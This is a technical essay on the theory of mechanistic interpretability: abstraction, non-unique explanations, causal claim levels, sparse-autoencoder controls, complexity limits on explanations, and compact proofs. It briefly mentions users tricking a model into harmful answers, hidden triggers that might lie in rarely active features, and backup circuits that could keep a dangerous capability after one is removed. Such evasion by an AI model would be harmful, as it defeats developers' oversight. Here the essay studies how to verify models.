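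The compositional account also ranks explanations that are faithful enough by length, with the shortest first. Researchers can redraw the parts to find a shorter explanation, as long as the model's function stays the same. For example, a network may use the same neurons to identify an animal and its colour, but researchers may be able to redraw it as two separate parts that are each easy to explain. Ranking by length partly answers the non-linear dilemma. A map that stores the right answer for every possible swap would be enormously long, so it would rank below a simple map if researchers count the map as part of the explanation.

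Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues acknowledge that the length of an explanation depends on the language it uses and on what its reader already knows. They therefore measure the complexity of the redrawn model, which a computer can do, and argue that simpler models allow shorter explanations for people. Their account is also compatible with causal abstraction, because they can measure the error d on interventions as well as ordinary inputs, which requires an explanation to be right about causes too. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) derives many versions of causal abstraction from one general definition.

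### A perfect match that nobody can follow

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues describe the goal of mechanistic interpretability as finding intelligible algorithms that faithfully simplify a network. Causal abstraction defines when an algorithm is a faithful simplification, but it doesn't test whether the algorithm is intelligible. For example, a description that has one variable for each neuron and copies the network's rules will match the network under every interchange intervention, but it won't make the network any easier to understand.

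A much smaller description can have the same problem. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rule with a thousand conditions joined by "and". The rule could be well defined and each condition easy to understand, but no person could keep track of them all.

People can understand "Add a and b, then add c" because almost everyone has learned to add. A description that used an operation its reader had never learned could have the same accuracy score. To find out whether the reader understands a description, researchers would have to show it to them and ask what will happen when S changes from 3 to 9.

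## Can two different explanations of a network both be right?

A description can pass every swap that researchers try on a network and still have rivals that pass the same swaps. Exclusive-or is about the simplest function that shows how. It takes two inputs, a and b, each 0 or 1, and returns 1 if exactly one of them is 1. One way to compute it is

(a or b) and not (a and b),

and another is

(a and not b) or (b and not a).

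The two formulas always give the same output, but their intermediate values differ:

| a, b | a or b | a and b | a and not b | b and not a | output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that fits the evidence and the stated assumptions, ignoring differences that don't matter, such as the order in which it lists the neurons. Outputs alone can't identify either formula, so the evidence has to come from inside the network.

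### What could decide between the formulas

Suppose a network has a layer of two neurons, one active when at least one input is 1 and the other active only when both are. This layer responds identically to (0, 1) and (1, 0). The second formula's intermediate values differ between those inputs, so the layer can't represent them, and the first formula is the better description. If the neurons instead compute "a and not b" and "b and not a", they respond identically to (0, 0) and (1, 1). This rules out the first formula, because its intermediate values differ between those inputs.

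With a third neuron, this evidence can disappear. Let x copy a, let y copy b, and let z be 1 only when both inputs are 1. The network answers 1 if x + y − 2z is more than ½. The layer now holds every intermediate value in the table. For example, "a or b" is x + y − z, and "a and not b" is x − z. The total splits in two ways:

x + y − 2z = (x + y − z) − z = (x − z) + (y − z).

The first split subtracts "a and b" from "a or b", as in the first formula. The second adds the two halves of the second formula. Researchers could test either formula with interchange interventions, which copy an intermediate value from one run into another, and both would score 100%. Some of these swaps put the neurons into states that no real input produces, but this happens with both formulas, so it gives no reason to prefer either one.

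Both descriptions of this network are right. The network contains the values in each formula, and changing those values has the effects each formula predicts. The descriptions would conflict only if someone claimed that one of them was the network's sole method.

### Counting the explanations that pass

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on logical functions and kept them small enough to check every candidate explanation. They searched for explanations in two ways. In one, they looked for a circuit that reproduces the behaviour by itself, then worked out what it computes. In the other, they started with an algorithm and looked for places in the network that fit it.

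One of the networks computed exclusive-or with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It contained 85 circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. A reading of a circuit assigns a logical operation to every neuron, and each circuit had an average of 535.8 valid readings, giving about 45,500 explanations of a function with only four possible inputs. With the second strategy, the team found 159 perfect ways to map two algorithms onto the network.

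Some of these readings may differ only in notation. A neuron that is active only when both inputs are 1 computes "and" if we read high activation as true, and "not both" if we read low activation as true. But relabelling can't explain why two different algorithms both fit. Méloux and colleagues conclude that the usual tests in mechanistic interpretability do not guarantee a unique explanation.

Researchers could choose the simplest explanation that passes, but Méloux and colleagues doubt that simplicity is enough. One difficulty is that simplicity depends on which operations count as basic. For exclusive-or, the first formula takes four operations and the second takes five when written with "and", "or" and "not", but both take three if "and not" counts as a single operation.

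These are toy networks, and the numbers don't carry over to language models. A function with four inputs constrains its explanation very little, whereas an explanation of a language model would have to fit an enormous range of behaviour. But a larger network also has more parts that could form a rival circuit. The team also found more than one circuit in a network that recognises handwritten digits, so the problem isn't limited to logical functions.

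### The argument for one ideal explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that researchers do have a single target, which they call the ur-explanation. It is the idealised account of a model's behaviour on some range of inputs, in terms of the structures the model has learned. Their argument adapts the philosopher Hilary Putnam's defence of scientific theories. For example, satellite navigation relies on relativity, and it would be a miracle if it worked so well while relativity was badly wrong.

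Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that it would be a miracle for neural networks to make accurate predictions about new cases if the networks' representations matched nothing in the world. They apply the same reasoning to a researcher's explanation of a network. Suppose the explanation accurately predicts the activations at every layer, and interventions confirm that those activations act as representations. This would also be a miracle if the explanation were unrelated to the model's workings, so it is probably close to the ur-explanation. They add that ur-explanations are unique.

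The argument gives a good reason to think that a very successful explanation is roughly true. Its conclusions also include uniqueness, but no premise supports the claim that only one explanation can be so successful.

The toy networks are weak evidence against the rest of the argument, because fitting four known cases is no miracle and Ayonrinde and Jaburi ask for more than a match in outputs. Their test would even reject both formulas for the three-neuron network as they stand. Someone who knows only the values of "a or b" and "a and b" can't tell whether x or y is active, and someone who knows only the second formula's values can't tell (0, 0) from (1, 1). Adding a − b to the first account and "a and b" to the second fixes this. Both accounts then predict every activation, so two explanations pass even this strict test.

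A defender could reply that the repaired accounts are one explanation written in two sets of coordinates. This seems reasonable, but then whether an explanation is unique depends on which differences we decide to ignore. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) study the related problem of how to tell whether two models share an interpretation, and note that the field has no precise notion of a valid interpretation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also concede that the tests researchers use in practice may be much too weak to show that an explanation matches a model's workings.

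### Association, intervention and counterfactual

If several explanations fit the evidence, a researcher should claim only what those explanations have in common. Joshi and colleagues use a three-level scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl to work out how much an experiment supports. Evidence from one level doesn't justify a claim at a higher level.

Association is the lowest level. Researchers record some activations h on many prompts and find that they predict whether the model refuses:

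p(refusal | h) ≠ p(refusal).

This shows that someone can tell from the activations whether the model refuses. The activations may still not cause the refusal, because an earlier layer might encode something else that affects both.

At the level of intervention, researchers set the activations to a chosen value h′ and compare

p(refusal | do(h := h′)) with p(refusal),

where "do" marks a value that someone has imposed. A difference shows that changing these activations changes how often the model refuses the tested prompts. It doesn't show that they are the only route to refusal.

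A counterfactual claim concerns one particular occasion. For example, if a user tricked the model into answering a harmful request, the claim might be that the model would have refused had a certain activation been different. Researchers can run the same prompt again with that activation changed, whereas a doctor can't both give a patient a drug and withhold it on the same occasion. Researchers still have to specify what stays fixed, because the change may affect other parts of the network. Joshi and colleagues consider most counterfactual claims very hard to verify. They also classify claims that a part is necessary, or that it is the unique mechanism, as counterfactual.

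Calling a direction in a model's activations "the honesty feature" is a claim of the highest kind, but the evidence for it usually comes from the lower two. A probe may distinguish honest answers from dishonest ones, which is an association. Adding the direction to the activations may make the model more honest, which is the result of an intervention. But the direction might also encode politeness or caution, or work through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. To support the stronger claim, Joshi and colleagues would want to see the direction work on very different prompts without changing other behaviour.

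Even then, it may be wrong to speak of "the" direction, because different directions can have the same effect. In the three-neuron network, adding 1 to x raises the total by as much as adding 1 to y, although these directions are at right angles. *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* proves that, under realistic conditions, a steering vector can't be uniquely determined from a model's behaviour. It also reports that, in several models, perturbations at right angles to the original vector worked nearly as well. Extra assumptions can make the vector identifiable, for example that the relevant variables are statistically independent, or that the vector must work in several different settings.

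### Audits of causal claims

In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues checked 186 claims from 50 papers on the internal workings of models to see how often the wording went beyond the evidence. About 53.5% of the claims had wording that called for a higher level of evidence than the experiment provided, or 47% if phrases such as "the circuit" count as convention. Typically, the paper described an intervention with a verb such as "encodes".

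AI models did most of the labelling. People checked claims from only 12 of the papers against the originals, and the coding scheme ignored hedges such as "may encode". Many researchers also use "encodes" to mean only that a probe can find the information. Joshi and colleagues warn against citing the figure as evidence that the findings are untrustworthy. The figure measures how easily a reader could interpret a claim as stronger than its evidence supports.

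Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, checked whether interpretability papers state the assumptions behind their causal claims. Researchers who infer a mechanism from an intervention may assume, for example, that a circuit includes every route to the behaviour, and that the intervention doesn't activate a dormant route. Economists commonly state such assumptions so that others can challenge them. Lin and Liu first examined ten papers, which they chose by hand and which a single coder assessed. None had a section on these assumptions, although six discussed them in part. Five treated a good test score as support for a causal claim without saying what else the claim required, and three more did so partially. The two that distinguished the score from the causal claim were both studies of how the tests fail.

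Two people then coded 30 papers independently. They found no section dedicated to assumptions in any of them, and found that 19 to 26 used test scores in place of assumptions, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements. But the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details. An abstract seldom shows whether a paper has a section on assumptions, so the failure to find one tells us little beyond the ten papers that were read in full. The coders agreed on whether assumptions were disclosed for only 57% of papers, compared with about 42% expected by chance.

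Neither audit can establish how common the problem is, but their recommendations don't depend on the exact rate, because a causal claim needs assumptions whether or not anyone states them. Lin and Liu ask authors to list these assumptions, test at least one, and say how the conclusions would change if it failed. Authors who make no causal claim could say so.

### Features from random networks and different seeds

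Sparse autoencoders raise the same problem on a larger scale, because many dictionaries can rebuild the same activations about equally well. One control is to apply the method to an untrained network.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia, a family of open language models, with random numbers. They trained autoencoders on the resulting activations and had a language model describe the features. The model then used each description to judge whether the right words were marked in a passage. In the largest model tested (6.9 billion parameters), features from the random and trained versions got similar scores. Scores fell close to chance only in a control that gave every word a new random code each time it appeared.

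The descriptions of the random network's features may have been right. A random network still responds consistently to each word, and most words are rare, so an autoencoder can find features that respond to a particular word. Features from the random networks tended to respond to one or a few words at every depth, while those from the trained networks became less tied to single words in later layers. A high score therefore shows that a description fits a feature, but not that training produced the feature. The control also has limits, since scores separated trained models from random ones better when the models were small, and an earlier study of chess-playing networks found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones.

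In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used trained language models but randomised parts of the autoencoder. These versions scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 on a test of editing the model's knowledge, while ordinary autoencoders scored 0.90 and 0.72. One version was not fully random, because it let each dictionary direction move up to about 37 degrees from its random start, enough to bring it noticeably closer to a real feature.

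The team's other experiment avoids this objection because it used artificial activations, which the team built from 3,200 known features. The features' frequencies varied widely, as they do in language models. Three of four autoencoder designs accounted for 71% of the variation in the activations but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and nearly all the features they recovered were common ones. The fourth recovered 43%. Rebuilding activations well is therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the features behind them.

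Another control changes only the seed, the number that determines an autoencoder's random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired up the features of two autoencoders and counted a pair as shared if their directions were close enough. When each autoencoder had 131,000 features and was trained on Llama 3 8B, only 30% were shared. With smaller dictionaries for a smaller model, 42% were shared. Many of the features that appeared in only one run had clear descriptions, so a clear description didn't show that a feature would reappear with another seed. Autoencoders with the standard penalty on large coefficients agreed more across seeds than those of a newer design, which keeps a fixed number of the largest coefficients. Paulo and Belrose suggest treating a dictionary as a useful way to divide up the activations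 rather than as the list of features the model uses.

A larger study makes the disagreement look less serious. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, though this isn't directly comparable with the 30% figure because the model, dictionary size and matching rule were different. Most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. The unstable features mattered less. Removing them did little damage to the rebuilt activations or the model's predictions, even when the team removed four times as many to compensate for their being active less often.

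The unstable features also occupied largely the same region of activation space in every run, although their individual directions changed. Similarly, the two formulas for the three-neuron network describe the same three numbers along different axes. Much of the difference between seeds may therefore come from how each autoencoder divides a region that they all find. But features with little effect on average could still matter on rare prompts, so someone looking for a hidden trigger can't dismiss them on this evidence.

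### Where several explanations are enough

Méloux and colleagues also consider a pragmatic reply to their result. If an explanation lets people predict and control what a network does, perhaps it doesn't need to be unique. This is convincing when the competing explanations give the same answers to everything the user wants to know. Either formula for the three-neuron network correctly predicts every output and the effect of every swap it describes, so people can use whichever they find easier. Similarly, a developer who wants to steer a model towards politeness can choose any vector that works in tests, provided the tests cover the conditions in which people will use the model.

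The reply fails when rival explanations make the same predictions on the tests but different ones elsewhere. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish, which requires a choice between masculine and feminine. In its training data, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that triggers the masculine form could therefore stand for "doctor" or for "male", and both readings fit the data. If it stands for "doctor", the model is choosing a gender based on profession, which may be an undesirable bias. If it stands for "male", the model is only expressing a gender given in the text. Distinguishing the two readings requires sentences that break the pattern in the training data, such as ones about women doctors or men in other jobs.

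Joshi and colleagues argue against judging interpretability only by success on practical tasks. Passing a test is evidence about other situations only if it rules out explanations that would pass the test but fail in those situations. A user who needs an explanation to hold on new inputs therefore needs some identifiability, though not necessarily a unique explanation.

Showing that a network has no other way to do something is harder still. Each of the 85 circuits for exclusive-or reproduces the function by itself, so a developer who disabled one might leave another intact. The same could happen with a dangerous capability in a language model. One accurate explanation would show how the model can use that capability, but developers would have to rule out every other way to show that they had removed it.

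## How short can a complete explanation of a model be?

A model's weights, together with the code that runs them, explain the model without leaving anything out, but they are very long. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (Suzuki and Wang, 2026) considers a model with 7 billion weights, which is small for 2026. At 8 bits per weight, that is 56 billion bits. People read English at about 238 words a minute, with an average of 4.6 characters per word and 7 bits per character. At that speed, someone reading day and night would get through about 4 billion bits a year and need about 14 years to read the weights. Memorising them is even less realistic, since the record for reciting pi is 70,000 digits, or about 233,000 bits.

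After 14 years the reader would still not know how the model works. But the weights may be a wasteful way to describe it, so a much shorter text might be just as complete.

### The shortest program

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. The string "01" repeated a million times has two million characters, but one line of code prints it. A sequence of two million coin tosses almost certainly has no such program. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs more than ten bits shorter than that, so fewer than one string in a thousand has a program that short.

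Changing the programming language changes an object's complexity by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates one language into the other. No algorithm can compute the complexity of every object, but the length of any program that prints an object is an upper limit on its complexity.

In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) applies this measure to explanations. Rao treats a model as a function f from inputs to outputs and an explanation as a function g, and proves that if g agrees with f on every input, g must be as complex as f. This follows almost directly from the definition, because two functions that always agree are the same function and have the same shortest program.

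This result doesn't put the limit anywhere near 56 billion bits. If a network adds two numbers and keeps only the last two digits of the sum, one line explains all its outputs, however many weights it has. *Intrinsic Barriers to Explaining Deep Foundation Models* (Tan and Liu, 2025) argues that current models, with hundreds of billions of weights, are too large for people to understand. The paper doesn't prove this, and the adding network shows that a proof can't rest on the number of weights alone.

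### A limit that depends on the task

Suzuki and Wang look instead at how complex the model's task is. For an input x, such as a prompt, let y be the output the task calls for and Q(y | x) the probability that the model gives it. They measure performance by the logarithm of the model's perplexity, −log₂ Q(y | x). This is 0 bits if the model is certain to give y and 3 bits if it gives y with probability 1/8, so lower is better.

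An explanation eₓ covers what the model does with the input x. It is completely faithful if a fixed program, the interpreter, can use it to compute the probability of every possible output to any precision. This is a strict form of behavioural faithfulness. Suzuki and Wang suggest counting the activations as part of the output to cover the model's internal steps as well.

The conditional complexity C(y | x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs y when given x. It is small if y is x in capital letters, and large if y is a long string with no pattern and unrelated to x.

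Suzuki and Wang proved that for every model, input and output,

−log₂ Q(y | x) + L|eₓ| + 2 log₂(L|eₓ| + 1) ≥ C(y | x) + c,

where |eₓ| is the number of characters in the explanation, L is the largest number of bits that any character takes, and c is a constant that doesn't depend on the model, the input or the output. The same inequality holds for averages over all the inputs and outputs in the model's environment. Apart from the constant and the logarithmic term, the expected log-perplexity plus the length of the explanation can't be less than the expected complexity of the outputs.

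Their proof makes the explanation part of a program that outputs y. Divide the line from 0 to 1 into segments, one for each possible output, and make each segment as long as that output's probability. About −log₂ Q(y | x) binary digits are enough to specify a point inside y's segment. Someone who has the input, the explanation and these digits can redraw the line, find the point and read off y. The explanation, the digits and instructions for doing this together make up a program that outputs y when given x. The shortest such program can't be longer than this one, which gives the inequality. The logarithmic term is the extra length needed to mark where the explanation ends, and the constant covers the instructions.

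It follows that four conditions can't all hold:

- The environment is complex, so the outputs it calls for have high complexity given the inputs.
- The model performs well, so its log-perplexity is low.
- The explanation is completely faithful.
- The explanation is short, which Suzuki and Wang consider necessary for people to understand it.

Developers of chat and image models can't simplify the world, and they won't accept worse models or unreadable explanations. Suzuki and Wang conclude that these developers should give up on completely faithful explanations and explain only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use.

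### How large the limit gets

The strength of this theorem depends on what counts as one output. For a chat model, Suzuki and Wang take the input to be the whole conversation so far and the output to be a complete reply. For an image model, the output is the list of all pixel values. A program can always quote the output y in full, so C(y | x), where x is the input, can't exceed the length of y by more than a constant. The theorem therefore never requires an explanation of what a model does with one input to be much longer than one output.

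At 7 bits a character, a reply of 500 words is about 16,000 bits, which takes two minutes to read. A colour image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels is about 25 million bits, which would take 55 hours at the same speed. Both figures are upper limits, because English text and most images contain patterns that allow shorter programs. For a chat reply, the theorem therefore allows a complete explanation that someone could read in two minutes or less. If the model always gives the same reply to a prompt, the reply itself is such an explanation, although the reader learns nothing from it about how the model works.

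The limit is lower still when the task has many acceptable outputs. Suppose a model's task is to imitate 1,000 coin tosses. A typical output has a complexity of about 1,000 bits, but a model that makes every sequence equally likely also has a log-perplexity of 1,000 bits. "It tosses a fair coin 1,000 times" explains this model completely. By the theorem's measure, the model performs badly, although no model could do better. Most prompts have many acceptable replies or images, so even the best model's log-perplexity accounts for part of the output's complexity.

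The theorem requires a long explanation only when outputs are complex and the model predicts them well. Suzuki and Wang's example is an environment where the correct output is always the same long, patternless string. A model that predicts this string must have memorised it, and a complete explanation of the model must contain it.

The constant c also matters because it includes the length of the interpreter. If explanations are in ordinary English, the interpreter has to process English and might be as large as a language model. A constant of billions of bits would make the limit useless for any single reply or image. The theorem is therefore more informative about explanations written in code, which a small interpreter can run.

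Suzuki and Wang also note that an explanation of the whole model must be at least as long as the explanation for any single input, up to a constant. This minimum length becomes much larger if we treat a long list of questions as one input. Suppose a model has memorised the birth dates of a million people born in the same century. Each date takes about 15 bits, so the answers take about 15 million bits, or 33 hours of reading. If the dates follow no pattern, a complete explanation has to include all of them, except any that the interpreter already contains. This is the most convincing form of the argument, because large language models have memorised many facts.

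### Long explanations and partial ones

Suzuki and Wang use length as a proxy for intelligibility, which has no good mathematical definition. They consider the objection that a long explanation might be easy to understand if it is regular, like "01" repeated a million times. They answer that a regular explanation always has a short equivalent, which the theorem also rules out.

That answer doesn't cover a list of birth dates, which is long and irregular but easy to use. People learn the short rule that the names are in alphabetical order, then look up the one they want without reading or remembering the rest. This works only if each part makes sense without the others, and a network's layers usually don't. We also can't tell from the number of bits which parts depend on each other.

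A short explanation can also be hard to use. A few lines of code can compute the digits of pi, but nobody can tell what the millionth digit is just by reading the code. Kolmogorov complexity doesn't account for how long a program takes to run, which Suzuki and Wang list as a limitation of their result.

Their theorem also applies only to completely faithful explanations. An explanation that is wrong about a single input escapes it. Rao describes what happens in between by asking, for each length k, how small the error can be:

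ε(k) = the smallest error of any explanation g with complexity of at most k.

The error can be an average over the inputs a model usually meets or the worst case over all inputs. Allowing longer explanations never increases the error, which reaches zero when the allowed length k equals the model's complexity. A much shorter explanation may still have a small average error. For example, if an adding network gets 50 of its 10,000 questions wrong, the explanation "it adds" is 99.5% accurate.

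Patternless functions don't allow such savings. Suppose f's output for each of many inputs is yes or no, chosen at random. There are so few short explanations that almost certainly every one less than about 18% as long as the full table of outputs is wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. An explanation nearly as long as the table could list nearly all the outputs, so Rao is wrong to claim that explanations of that length also have this error rate.

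An explanation can also be shorter if it covers fewer inputs. Rao shows how to approximate a smooth function by dividing its inputs into boxes and giving one value for each box. With ten inputs and ten divisions of each, this takes 10 billion boxes. If the explanation covers only half the range of each input, there are five divisions of each, and it takes 5¹⁰, or about 10 million, boxes. This is why an explanation of one loan decision and similar ones can be much shorter than an explanation of everything the bank's model might do.

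Rao and Suzuki and Wang both conclude that regulators can't demand explanations that are simple as well as perfectly accurate. But an explanation that leaves things out may still support a guarantee about every input, if the guarantee doesn't have to specify every output.

### Trading the length of a proof for its strength

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, turned explanations into guarantees of this kind. They trained 151 small transformers to return the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each had a single attention head and no neurons, and their average accuracy was 99.92%.

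There are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 17 million. Running a model on all of them proves exactly how accurate it is, but takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations and requires no understanding of the model.

By studying the weights, the team found that a model attends most to the largest of four numbers and then copies it. Each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number smaller by one. The order of the four numbers hardly matters.

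Knowing how the parts of the model fit together is enough to shorten the proof. Because of the way attention averages its inputs, a model that is right on certain simple sequences, with at most three different numbers each, must also be right on related, more varied sequences. The proof therefore has to check only the simple ones, which takes about four million times fewer operations and guarantees an accuracy of 95.3%. The model's actual accuracy is higher because it also gets some of the remaining inputs right, but the proof can't show that.

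Using the whole explanation can make proofs shorter still. For example, if attention depends almost entirely on the size of each number, a proof can replace a large table of attention scores with a single list. The scores don't fit this pattern exactly, so the proof has to assume the worst case for whatever is left over. If the explanation is false, the guarantee will therefore be weak but still true.

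These proofs can also give weaker guarantees because they combine worst cases that never occur together. Suppose one part of the model depends on the numbers p and q, and another on q and r. A quick proof finds the worst value of each part separately, even if q must be 5 for one and 60 for the other. If the second part depends mostly on q, the proof can move most of that part's effect into the first calculation, so that both use the same q. This change doubled the guaranteed accuracy with about the same amount of computation.

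| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% | 2³⁰ |
| Check only simpler sequences | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Use the whole explanation | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| The same, with worst cases taken separately | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 2¹³ |

The last column is Gross and colleagues' measure of what a proof leaves unexplained. It counts the numbers someone would still have to look up to describe the model's behaviour, assuming the explanation behind the proof is right. Without any explanation, they would have to look up a score for each of the 64 possible answers on each of the 17 million inputs, or 2³⁰ numbers.

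Shorter proofs tended to leave fewer dimensions unexplained, which supports the idea that understanding a model means compressing a description of what it does. Among proofs that used the same method, guarantees were stronger for models whose attention scores fit the explanation more closely, so accuracy matters too. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends compact proofs as a way to test an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together.

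Proof length is in one way a better measure than Kolmogorov complexity, because it includes the work of applying the explanation. A program that computes pi is short, but a proof that pi's millionth digit is 1 might be very long.

### Larger proofs and their obstacles

Proofs can also help researchers choose between rival explanations. Two earlier teams had given different accounts of how small networks learn to combine permutations, which are ways of reordering a set of objects. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) proposed a third account that draws on both. The researchers tried to turn each account into a proof, but couldn't get a useful guarantee from the earlier accounts alone. For permutations of five objects, their own account gave proofs that ran three times faster than checking every input, and guaranteed at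 least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Their account may be incomplete for the other 55%.

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied networks that add angles on a clock with 59 hours. Earlier researchers had found out what the neurons do with the angles only by trying every input. Yip and colleagues found that each neuron calculates the area of a thin rectangle, and that the sum of these areas approximates the area under a curve. If α and β are the angles of the two inputs and γ is the angle of a possible answer, the neurons approximate

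∫ max(0, cos((α + β)/2 + φ)) cos(γ + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(α + β − γ),

where φ goes once round the circle. The right-hand side is largest for the correct answer. Mathematicians know how to limit the error when rectangles replace a curve, so the team could limit the error in the neurons' output without running the network on every pair of numbers. The time this takes grows only in proportion to the number of weights.

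People had to work out each of these proofs by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how a proof could come from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that finds features across several layers at once. The method treats each neuron as if only its strongest feature affected it, and counts the effect of the others as error. In a model with 33 million weights that writes simple stories, the strongest feature supplied on average only 30% of the total effect on a neuron. The researchers raised this to 60% by training the crosscoder differently, and it still rebuilt the activations almost as accurately. Even so, the proof gives a meaningful guarantee only within a single layer of neurons.

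The main obstacle is that errors can add up. Suppose a hundred parts of a network each add an error of +1 or −1, and nobody knows of any pattern in the signs. The errors will mostly cancel, leaving a total of about 10 in either direction. But a proof has to allow for all of them having the same sign, which gives a total of 100. In Gross and colleagues' models, allowing for the worst case in this way produced a limit on the error orders of magnitude larger than the actual error. The researchers suspect that there is often no short explanation of why errors cancel.

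### Counting surprise

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded Gross and colleagues' work, thinks this obstacle will make proofs unworkable for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes assuming there is no pattern wherever nobody has found one. Mathematicians reason the same way when they expect a tenth of the digits of pi to be zeros, which nobody has proved. ARC calls an explanation that relies on this assumption a heuristic explanation. For the models that pick the largest number, this approach gave estimates much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs did. But the estimates are not guarantees, and they may have to be revised if someone discovers a new pattern.

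ARC judges such explanations by how much surprise they leave. An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so a coin that lands heads carries one bit. The total is

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

The first term counts the facts that the explanation takes as given. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour would still be if the explanation were true. They correspond roughly to the length of a proof and the tightness of its guarantee, but both terms are in bits, so it makes sense to add them.

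ARC's example is a circuit with eight inputs, each true or false. The two halves of the circuit process the same inputs through AND, OR and NOT gates, and a final OR gate combines their results. The circuit looks random, but it outputs "true" for all 256 combinations of inputs.

| What someone has noticed | Explanation | Behaviour, given the explanation | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
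| The final gate is OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Each AND in one half also matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each output is as surprising as a coin toss. An OR gate with random inputs gives "true" three quarters of the time, so describing the final gate adds one bit to the explanation and reduces the remaining surprise to 256 × log₂(4/3), or about 106 bits. The pattern in the NOT gates makes the two halves slightly more likely to disagree, but describing it adds 15 bits and removes only about 15 bits of surprise. Describing the pattern in the AND and OR gates adds another 7 bits and removes all the remaining surprise. One half always gives the opposite of the other, so exactly one of them is true, and the final OR gate must output "true".

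ARC chose one half of this circuit at random and built the other as its exact opposite, so it has reason to think that no better explanation exists. But nobody knows in advance what patterns a trained network contains. The totals also depend on what people treat as random, since the figure of three quarters comes from assuming that the two inputs to the final gate are random and independent.

Surprise accounting handles memorised facts sensibly. A lookup table is a poor explanation of a network that adds, because "it adds" leaves much less total surprise. But if no explanation leaves less total surprise than the table, ARC considers the table good enough. If a model has memorised a million unrelated birth dates, a 15-million-bit list of them would then be a satisfactory explanation, though few people would read it.

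## Does every behaviour of a network have an explanation that can be found?

Mathematicians expect each digit to appear equally often in π, although nobody has proved it. The mathematician Timothy Gowers explains this confidence with the principle that outrageous coincidences in mathematics have reasons. If 3 made up 11% of the digits instead of 10%, someone should be able to say why, even if nobody could prove it. Mathematicians see no sign of such a reason, and it would be odd if one had no visible effect on the first million digits.

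The Alignment Research Center (ARC) applies the same thinking to neural networks in *A computational no-coincidence principle*. A trained language model predicts text far better than a network with random weights. If nothing in its structure accounted for this, it would be an outrageous coincidence. Gowers's principle is too informal to test, so ARC proposed a mathematical version about circuits made of logic gates.

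### A coincidence in a circuit

These circuits turn one string of 0s and 1s into another, and are not parts of a neural network. A gate is reversible if you can always work out its input from its output. NOT is reversible, but AND is not, because three different inputs give 0. A circuit built only from reversible gates never sends two inputs to the same output, so it only rearranges the possible strings.

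Let C be a reversible circuit that takes 3n bits and returns 3n bits. C has property P if no input ending in n zeros gives an output that also ends in n zeros.

When n is 10, the strings have 30 bits, and 2²⁰ of them, or about a million, end in ten zeros. If C shuffles strings at random, each of these inputs has a chance of 1 in 1,024 of giving an output that ends in ten zeros. We should therefore expect about 1,024 such hits. The chance of none is about e⁻¹⁰²⁴, or 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵. In general,

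chance of no hits ≈ (1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ).

Some circuits have the property anyway. One that applies NOT to all 30 bits turns the final zeros into ones, so it never produces a hit. The reason is obvious in this case, and ARC conjectures that there is always a reason that someone could write down briefly. In full, the computational no-coincidence conjecture is that there exists an algorithm V, the verifier, which runs in polynomial time and receives a reversible circuit C and an advice string π, such that:

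- for every C that has property P, some advice string of length polynomial in the size of C makes V accept;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice string makes V accept.

"Polynomial" means that the time or length grows no faster than some fixed power of the circuit's size. ARC suspects that the advice doesn't need to be much longer than the circuit.

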